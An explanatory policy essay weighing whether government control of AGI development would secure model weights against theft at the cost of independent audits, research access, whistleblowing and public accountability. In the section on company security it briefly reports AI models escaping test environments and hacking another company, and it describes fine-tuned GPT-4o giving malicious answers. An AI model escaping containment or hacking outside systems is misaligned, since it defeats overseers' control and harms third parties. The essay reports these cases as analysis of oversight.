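# Would state control secure AGI weights better but reduce outside scrutiny of AI safety?

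## Model weights, state control and outside scrutiny

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. If a company builds AGI, foreign intelligence services will want to steal it. Some people, most famously the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argue that only a government could stop them. Others reply that a government would make the work secret, which would shut out the people most likely to catch a safety failure.

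A thief would try to copy a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights of leading models already filled terabytes of storage in 2024. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights pays none of that. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture (its basic structure), which the weights may reveal, and needs computers to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. RAND pointed to one clear and one arguable instance of a leading model leaking permanently, involving models from Meta and Mistral.

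A company cannot keep a model's weights only on a disconnected disk, because chips must load them into memory to run the model. Researchers need the weights for experiments, staff use the model in their own work, customers reach it over the internet, and some customers run it on their own machines. Each use opens a route to the weights. Their size helps the defender a little. Copying one terabyte out through a connection that carries one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days, so a guard watching the connection has that long to notice.

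### Forms of state control, and state help

State control here means that a government decides who may hold, run and see inside a model. The simplest form is ownership, in which the government buys or seizes a company or builds its own laboratory.

A government could also create a single national project without owning the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) outlines how the Defense Production Act might allow this. The Act lets a US president compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to that effort. A president could assign scarce computing power to one project, so that nobody else could train a leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that a literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, but that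 its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

So far, the government has used the Defense Production Act broadly, but its demands on AI companies have been much milder than an order to hand over a model. Congress wrote the Act to mobilize industry for war, and presidents of both parties have since turned it into a general tool of economic intervention, according to Grabow (2026) in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. The Biden administration used it to demand safety test results from AI companies, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The executive order behind that demand lasted only until January 2025.

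Binding security rules for private firms are harder to classify as state or private control, because the answer depends on what the rules cover. A company that must post guards at every data center still decides who sees the model, but it loses that decision if the government must approve each person who gets access, regardless of who owns the company's shares.

With state help, the government supplies intelligence about attackers, background checks on staff or physical protection, and the company keeps control of its model. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program of this kind, with work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities, to give government and industry the option of very strong protection if they need it. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) call for Washington to treat the companies' security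 as a national security responsibility, and no longer as a private business decision. That could in principle lead to help or to binding rules.

US policy in 2026 has moved along this range. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model (one of the most advanced) before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order was not state control, because participation is voluntary and the government gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described a later framework, which the administration had not published, as licensing in all but name. Licensing releases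 would be a partial form of control, since it governs what a company may launch but not necessarily who holds the weights.

### Four channels of outside scrutiny

Outside scrutiny means examination of a model's safety by people who do not answer to those who build or command it. It works through four channels:

- Independent audit: outside evaluators test a model, or the safeguards around it, and judge whether the developer's safety claims hold up.
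- Academic access: researchers study models directly and publish results that other researchers can check.
- Whistleblowing: employees who see a danger take it to regulators, legislators or journalists when their managers will not act.
- Public accountability: voters, courts, legislatures and the press learn enough to demand changes from whoever is in charge.

All four require information to leave the building. Weight security, in the narrow sense, requires only that the file containing the weights stay inside, so an auditor's report can leave without exposing them. The two aims conflict when protection also covers information about the file, as it would under classification, which legally restricts information to people who need it and have government approval.

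### RAND's five security levels

Most of the debate about protecting weights uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Bradley and Jeff Alstott. They interviewed 32 experts (their conclusion says 31): six government national security staff, six security experts from industry, fourteen senior people at leading AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They also drew on academic, commercial and government literature.

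The team used this material to list 38 ways to steal weights, in nine broad categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The team included a method if they found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several of those experts testified to cases that never became public. The experts then rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and the security levels (SLs) are numbered to match those classes.

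| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but sensitive access |
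| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but a system at SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but split over the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Evidence is unlikely to settle this soon, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never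 come to light. The upper half of the scale is informed judgment and deserves less confidence than the neat table suggests.

Suppose a company has reached SL3 and wants SL5. It already keeps its weights on a few centrally managed systems, possibly in a secure cloud. Employees can access the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. The company runs an insider threat program, pays an elite outside team to attack its defenses, and has two independent layers of security.

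The levels are cumulative, so the company must first add everything in SL4. It installs hardware that caps how fast data can leave, bans unauthorized devices, vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and doubles its security layers to four. For SL5, it then moves the weights, except those in production use, onto a network with no outside connection and supervises everyone who enters. It writes its own software and builds its own hardware, or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it needs eight independent security layers. If a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault. Overall protection has to match what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information, though a company could in principle meet that standard without the government classifying anything.

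The plan's exception for production use is hard to secure because a model that serves customers has to be reachable. RAND judged that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". It recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and let only the model's answers out.

RAND wrote in 2024 that the critical measures against such attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)", and that it was unclear whether anyone would build them unprompted. But it thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, such as cutting the number of people with access, within about a year. It also said that SL5 was not yet possible, and that achieving all of it "will likely require assistance from the national security community".

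A government can assist a company without controlling it, for example by vetting its engineers or warning it about a compromised supplier while leaving every decision about the model to the company. Nevo's team considered only measures that AI organizations could take, put government action outside their scope, and did not compare public with private custody. Readers sometimes infer more from the sentence than it supports. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, reports it accurately but then turns at once to the possibility that the government will seek greater control, a separate step that needs its own argument.

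### From scale to standard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, extends the scale to the methods and know-how behind a model. These algorithmic insights sit in code, documents and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation can be enough to pass one on. Guarding them at the two highest levels could require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and might again require government support. Because these measures restrict what people may say, they constrain auditors and whistleblowers in a way that a cap on outgoing data does not.

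The other publication, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turns the top level into specifications. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

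Its design partly avoids RAND's difficulty with customers. It is intended mainly for a company whose AI has come close to automating AI research, so the model is valuable for internal use. The company develops, trains and uses the model on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves" on that network, each in a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if every other defense fails. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

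The facilities follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. All wireless equipment is banned, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals that a spy could use to reconstruct data, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors. However, the company's own security chief or site manager certifies the facility, rather than a government official as under the original rules.

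Staff are divided into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a private version of the disclosure form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months, with the highest levels screened most often. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including staff at the fourth level, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs everything they do. An outside auditor would presumably come under the same rule. SL5 itself therefore makes outside access somewhat harder, whether a company or a government runs the building.

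Thiergart and colleagues call this scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is strong enough. A company can check only the records it can legally access. If those checks prove inadequate against a foreign intelligence service, they suggest information sharing with the government, new legal authority, or classified contracts. Information sharing would be straightforward state help. A classified contract would bring the government's secrecy rules into the company along with its background checks.

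## Whether state control would make weights harder to steal

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner argued for state control in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He most fears a theft when AI is about to automate AI research. China could then use the stolen model for its own research and catch up at once, and the US would lose the lead it might have used to make the technology safe.

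He then argues that companies guard their secrets about as well as ordinary startups do. He writes that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important technical secrets, with almost no background checks. He also points out that Google DeepMind had rated itself level 0 on its own security scale of 0 to 4.

Aschenbrenner expects the attackers to get stronger. He thinks private firms could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, citing trading firms that keep secrets a rival could learn in an hour's conversation. But he expects China's leaders to commit billions of dollars and thousands of people to stealing AGI once they understand its significance.

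He concludes that only a government can defend against an attack on that scale, because it can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers and draw on the experience of the National Security Agency (NSA). He cites an unnamed security expert who estimates that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash program to improve security, if this were its top priority. According to the expert, cutting the chance of theft below 10% would take "more or less, a government project".

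In a later chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that such a project will exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast and does not insist on nationalization. The companies might merge into a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Aschenbrenner first writes that strong security will "only be possible with government help" and soon afterwards describes a government project, but he supports the move from one to the other with little more than one anonymous estimate.

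Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the US consultancy Gladstone AI, make the stronger claim in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that all the leading American AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They spent a year on the study, interviewed more than 100 specialists and inspected a data center with former special forces operators. During earlier work, company insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They also cite public cases, including a Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and state hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data.

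This evidence makes it plausible that Chinese intelligence has sources inside at least some of the companies. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has stolen model weights. The insiders are anonymous, Harris and Harris don't name a stolen model, and the public cases involve other kinds of data.

### How secure the companies are now

The 2024 estimates are now out of date. Harris and Harris found in April 2025 that most of the companies had improved somewhat. A month later, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with its model Claude Opus 4 and described them in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

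Anthropic gave an update in an August 2026 report on the risks of its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Anthropic designed these controls to stop cybercriminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown attacks. It says no leading AI developer can stop these last two groups yet. This level of protection is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale, and perhaps a little short of it, because SL3 covers some insiders. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls.

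An online essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, disputes even the more modest claim. It argues that weights can be no safer than the cloud companies' machines that hold them. ("RSP" is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks.) If the essay is right, Anthropic would have to defend against spies inside its suppliers.

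Several incidents became public in 2026, but none was a theft of weights. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key also opened Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the hole the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors could use the model but not copy it. A month earlier, leaked documents had revealed that Mythos existed (Curry, 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*).

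Two further cases, both from 2026, involved AI models getting out of environments that were supposed to contain them. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real computer systems because someone had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. These cases bear on theft indirectly, because the plans for SL5 depend on networks that are truly cut off from the internet.

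Aschenbrenner's premise therefore holds in a milder form. At least one leading company now has much better security than an ordinary startup, but it does not claim it could stop a determined state. No foreign government has been publicly confirmed to have stolen a leading US company's closed weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because the best state attacks rarely come to light.

### What a government can add

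The current US example of state help is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It gives the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
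- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies cannot do alone
- physical and digital protection for data centers

*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, confirms that this part is voluntary. The memorandum sets no security level for companies to reach, and everything in it depends on money that Congress has already approved. One clause leans toward state control, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without government approval. That clause protects the military's supply of AI but does little to stop theft.

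Most of what a government could offer is compatible with private control:

| Contribution | What the government adds | Does it need state control? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warnings based on secret sources | No, agencies can brief a company's security staff |
| Counterintelligence | Power to investigate and watch suspected spies | No, the FBI can investigate at a private firm |
| Guarded sites | Armed protection and knowledge of how states attack buildings | No, the government can guard a company's site |
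| Money | Funds for secure chips and new buildings | No, grants or contracts are enough |
| Staff vetting | Access to records that a company cannot lawfully search | Not if the company still decides whom to hire |
| Criminal penalties | Prison for people who steal or leak secrets | No for theft; broader secrecy penalties need classification or a new law |
| Relief from commercial pressure | Freedom to accept slow, expensive security | It needs rules that bind every competitor, which may or may not amount to control |

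Whether government vetting amounts to state control depends on how far it goes. US defense contractors employ people with government clearances and remain private companies, but a government veto over everyone who works with the weights would be a form of state control. Criminal law can protect the weights without state control, since US authorities arrested the Google engineer over the theft of a private company's secrets.

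Commercial pressure is the best argument for the state doing more than helping companies with security. Aschenbrenner observes that a security measure that slows research by 10% may badly hurt a company that adopts it alone, but if every American company adopted it, the country would keep most of its lead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now similarly argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if its rivals match them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, which include protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive.

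A law could require SL4 of every company without the government taking control of any models. A state project would also remove the need to please customers and investors, but it would still face pressure to move quickly. Harris and Harris, who want tight security, say that a national project would have to balance security against speed because China is competing.

A government could order a company to keep its best model off the market. Government help alone could not achieve this, and few companies would do it voluntarily for long. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the strongest attackers, so such an order might improve security more than guards and clearances combined.

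### What state control would leave exposed

If the model stays on the market, rivals can imitate it without access to the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, but it can save years of work. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this to leading US models. The agencies said six companies were involved and named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

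Anthropic tries to make its models' answers less useful for distillation (training other models on them) by summarizing the reasoning that users see. In its August report, it called these defenses "not yet highly robust". Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, adds that developers can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct questioning. A government that owned the model would have the same problem as long as the public could use it. If it blocked distillation, stealing the weights would become more attractive, which Anthropic expects its own defenses to cause.

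Taking the model off the market would make its weights much harder to steal, but the government would want to use it too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) records agreements in May 2026 to put eight companies' AI on the military's classified networks. Anthropic already had a version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and wrote in its February *Risk Report* (2026) that it did not monitor how people used that version. Cleared users on closed networks are a much smaller risk than the open internet, but a model that thousands of officials rely on cannot stay in a single locked building.

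Another limit is that a state project would buy from the same suppliers as the companies, as the Amazon clouds illustrate. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own.

Harris and Harris trace the problem to parts as small as the baseboard management controller, a server chip that monitors temperature and power and keeps working even when the server is off. Anyone who controls this chip has privileged access to the server, and one Taiwanese firm makes about 70% of the world's supply. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense was to control everything from the mine to final assembly. A government has more money and buying power for such a program than a company, but taking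 over a company would not replace the chips already in its servers, and moving production would still take years.

Moving the weights into one national project could make theft less likely, even though critics warn that it would give foreign spies a single target. Suppose five companies hold almost equally good models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one company loses its weights is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A single project would be safer even if it had a 50% chance of losing its weights. These numbers are invented, and two things would shrink the advantage. Companies with the same suppliers would tend to be breached together, so the 67% is probably too high. A single project would also attract the best efforts of every hostile intelligence service, and a spy inside it could reach the combined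 secrets of all five companies.

The project would lose some of its staff under strict vetting. US clearances normally go only to citizens, and Harris and Harris say that a large share of researchers at the leading American companies are Chinese nationals, which they consider a security risk because Chinese intelligence pressures people with family in China. But if a rule excluded these researchers, some would take their knowledge to foreign competitors. Others might refuse the constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" that Aschenbrenner proposes. No one knows how many would leave.

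### Why methods are harder to contain than weights

Staff who leave take algorithmic insights with them, which may be worth as much as the weights. A 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

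The team consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal or leak an insight. The experts thought that approaches through people, such as recruiting an employee or drawing one into conversation, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Engineers across a company may need an insight to do their jobs, and outsiders can sometimes infer it from how a model behaves. Even very valuable ideas can be easy to pass on. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that someone could have given it away in conversation at a party, and a limit on outgoing data would not have prevented that.

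The main defense is compartmentalization, where each person learns only what their work requires. Aschenbrenner is fairly optimistic about it because he thinks only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, so a company could vet and watch them closely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more cautious, since many techniques are useless until a wide group of engineers can apply them. They expect the strictest levels to disrupt daily work more than weight security does, because the rules have to cover conversations and documents as well as servers. A government can impose such rules with more legal force than an employer can, but it can't stop people from remembering the ideas they have learned.

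### The government's own record

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had almost everything that Aschenbrenner asks for. The US Army ran it, censored mail at its remote Los Alamos laboratory and divided up the work so that few people saw the whole. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there whom the British authorities had cleared, nevertheless gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs had passed on an insight, in RAND's sense, despite strict military control.

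Vetting can create records that are themselves worth stealing. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which handled most federal background checks, disclosed that hackers had taken the records of about 22 million people. US officials blamed China. The files listed debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, which a recruiter of spies would want to know about people with access to secrets.

The closest parallel to weights is a set of hacking tools from the NSA, the agency whose expertise Aschenbrenner most wants to borrow. Like weights, the tools were valuable files that anyone with a copy could use. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish them, and the following year attackers used one to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The public still does not know how the tools got out.

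In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organizations around the world, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. The Energy Department said the attack affected very few systems, and no classified information is known to have been lost. The case is partly a success for the government's practice of keeping its most sensitive work on separate networks. It also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's arguments, because he cites Russian hacks of Microsoft as a reason to turn to the government, which uses Microsoft's software too.

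These cases show that state control doesn't guarantee security, but not whether governments lose secrets more often than companies do. Calculating a failure rate would require counting both the thefts and the serious attempts, but spies hide their successes and victims often keep quiet about the ones they find. Governments also hold the secrets that foreign intelligence services want most, so they face more and better attacks and could have a worse record than companies even if their defenses are better.

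Secrets that stayed secret rarely make the news. Aschenbrenner gives one example, Enrico Fermi's 1940 measurements, which suggested that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. American physicists withheld the results, and German scientists later rejected graphite by mistake. It is hard to credit state control even for this success, because the physicists agreed to keep quiet roughly two years before the Army took over the research.

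## How classification would affect audits, research, whistleblowing and public accountability

Guarding weights limits who can copy a model, while classification limits who may know how it behaves. If testers find that a model deceives users in 3% of trials, publishing that number brings a thief no closer to the file. Some other facts about a model are riskier to publish:

| Information | Does it help someone steal the weights? | Does it help rivals or criminals in other ways? |
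|---|---|---|
| How often the model misbehaves in tests | No | Very little |
| What the model can do | Only by showing what the file is worth | Somewhat, by showing rivals what is possible |
| How the developer trained it | No | Yes, rivals can copy the methods |
| A trick that defeats its safeguards | No | Yes, until the developer fixes the flaw |
| How the developer protects the file | Yes | Very little |

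A developer worried about spies should therefore keep its defenses secret, and probably its training methods, but it can be fairly open about its models' bad behavior. Deciding what to disclose is harder when explaining a failure requires describing the training that caused it.

State control would let officials classify more information. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets them classify information only if the government owns, controls or commissioned it and its release could damage national security. Most of what a company learns about its own model doesn't meet these conditions unless the company is working on a classified contract, but nearly all of it would if the government took over the project.

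Officials would still have a choice about what to classify, and the order forbids using classification to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. But they would be judging their own project, and an official who releases a real secret risks far more than one who classifies a harmless document.

### Independent audits

A review by the nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI, shows how much criticism a private company will sometimes allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. Anthropic had just raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

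The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

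Someone who read only the public report would have been too reassured. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, for example, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, assuming it was not silently leaving out the worst.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review but did neither, so METR could publish its criticism. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. However, METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

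The two organizations also disagreed about automated research. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that risk in this area was very low. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

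If the work were classified, METR's staff would need government approval to see the evidence, and the project under review could still refuse them access by deciding that they had no need to see it. They would have to submit drafts to the government before publishing and could go to prison for revealing classified information. The government could also classify the fact that they disagreed. Anthropic's veto formally gave the company a similar power, but a company that suppresses a review risks its reputation with customers and staff.

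Reviewers with security clearances could still conduct audits, and they might see more than METR did, because a government can punish leaks more severely than a company can. But the public might never learn what they concluded.

### Academic research

Academics mostly study closed models as paying customers, and they can download models whose weights are public. This access has been enough for some important discoveries. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial service to train its GPT-4o model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. Other teams soon reproduced the effect, and OpenAI investigated it in its own models.

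A government can cut off this kind of access without classifying anything. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026, days after launch, because a government directive had barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI restricted another model to customers approved by the Trump administration and described this as temporary. Officials were worried about hacking, but a ban on foreign users also excludes many academics.

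If a state project classified its best model, academics without security clearance would lose access to it. They could still work on public models, and the 2009 order protects basic research that has no clear connection to national security. How much this limited their research would depend on how closely the public models resembled the classified one. In Betley's experiments the effect was weaker in GPT-3.5, an older model, so researchers who had only that model would have underestimated the problem.

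### Whistleblowing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects safety staff at leading AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The largest developers must also give staff a way to report concerns internally and anonymously.

The law is meant to protect employees whose job is to handle safety risks, and it does not cover going to the press. Companies have also tried to keep employees quiet by contract. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take away their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. An employee who tells a reporter about a safety problem can be fired or sued but usually doesn't risk prison.

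Someone who gives classified information to a reporter can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and US courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. Lawful disclosures go to managers, inspectors general (watchdogs inside government agencies) or Congress. In the intelligence agencies, an employee can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

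The whistleblower who complained in 2019 about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president used this route. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from the committees after the Justice Department advised that the law did not require him to send it. The committees received it about three weeks late, after the dispute had become public.

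The law forbids agencies from revoking whistleblowers' clearances in retaliation, but appeals stay largely inside the executive branch, and courts rarely second-guess clearance decisions. A researcher who lost a clearance could no longer work on the project. Unlike most company staff, however, cleared employees would have an official investigator to report to, with a legal right to see secret documents.

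### Public accountability

State ownership would let anyone request records about AGI development under the Freedom of Information Act, which applies to federal agencies but not to private companies. Classified records are exempt, but a requester can ask a judge to check whether the government has applied the exemption properly.

Courts can often force a company to hand over internal documents to people who sue it, but the government can refuse if it claims that disclosure would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court endorsed this privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The judges accepted the Air Force's claim without reading its accident report. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment on board.

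Congress can question both companies and agencies, but secrecy limits what its members can do with the answers. After OpenAI's models hacked another company, METR's president gave evidence at an open Senate hearing and published the text, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). If the project had been classified, the hearing would probably have been closed. Before 2013, Senator Ron Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk but could only hint at it. Most voters found out when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

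### Too few people to judge the danger

Critics of secret AGI development argue that it would leave the most important safety decisions to too few people. By default, only some technical teams, senior managers and security staff would know what the newest systems could do. Perhaps a few dozen of them would judge whether those systems could be trusted. They would have spent years on the project and would want to believe their methods worked. Political leaders could not easily check their judgment, because each outside expert consulted would be another possible leak.

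The critics argue that the number of people examining an advanced AI matters because nobody yet knows how to prove that it has the goals its developers intended. A larger and more varied group is more likely to notice a problem the original team missed. The critics also doubt that secrecy achieves much, because a capable foreign intelligence service would probably learn about the project anyway. During the Manhattan Project, Soviet agents knew more about the bomb than almost anyone in Congress.

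People less worried about secrecy reply that publishing a system's abilities would show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money, though it is uncertain how much this would speed them up. It is also unclear how many reviewers are enough. METR's three reviewers found weaknesses because they could read an internal report, and thousands of outsiders could not have found them without it. Betley's discovery, however, came from people with ordinary access and an unusual idea.

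The argument applies to any secret project, and companies keep secrets without classification too, as Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's old exit agreements show. Governments at least have inspectors general and elected overseers, who are sometimes effective even in secret programs. The CIA's inspector general criticized the agency's brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects in a classified 2004 report, and a Senate committee later investigated the program in depth. But the public did not see most of the inspector general's report until 2009, or a summary of the Senate report until 2014. Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them.

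The US government's radiation experiments are a historical test of whether officials use secrecy to hide danger and wrongdoing. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear program injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of whom did not know what they were receiving. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the program, ordered that any document on human experiments be classified as secret if it "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

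A congressional report described the injections in 1986 but attracted little attention. In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients, and a presidential committee then investigated. It counted nearly 4,000 government radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, most of which used doses too small to be likely to cause harm.

The memo is unusually direct evidence because it gives embarrassment and lawsuits as the reasons for secrecy. But it predates the Freedom of Information Act, modern inspectors general and the ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment. Private firms have hidden dangers for just as long. Tobacco companies concealed what they knew about smoking for decades, until lawsuits and leaked papers exposed them in the 1990s.

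### The unpublished US testing framework

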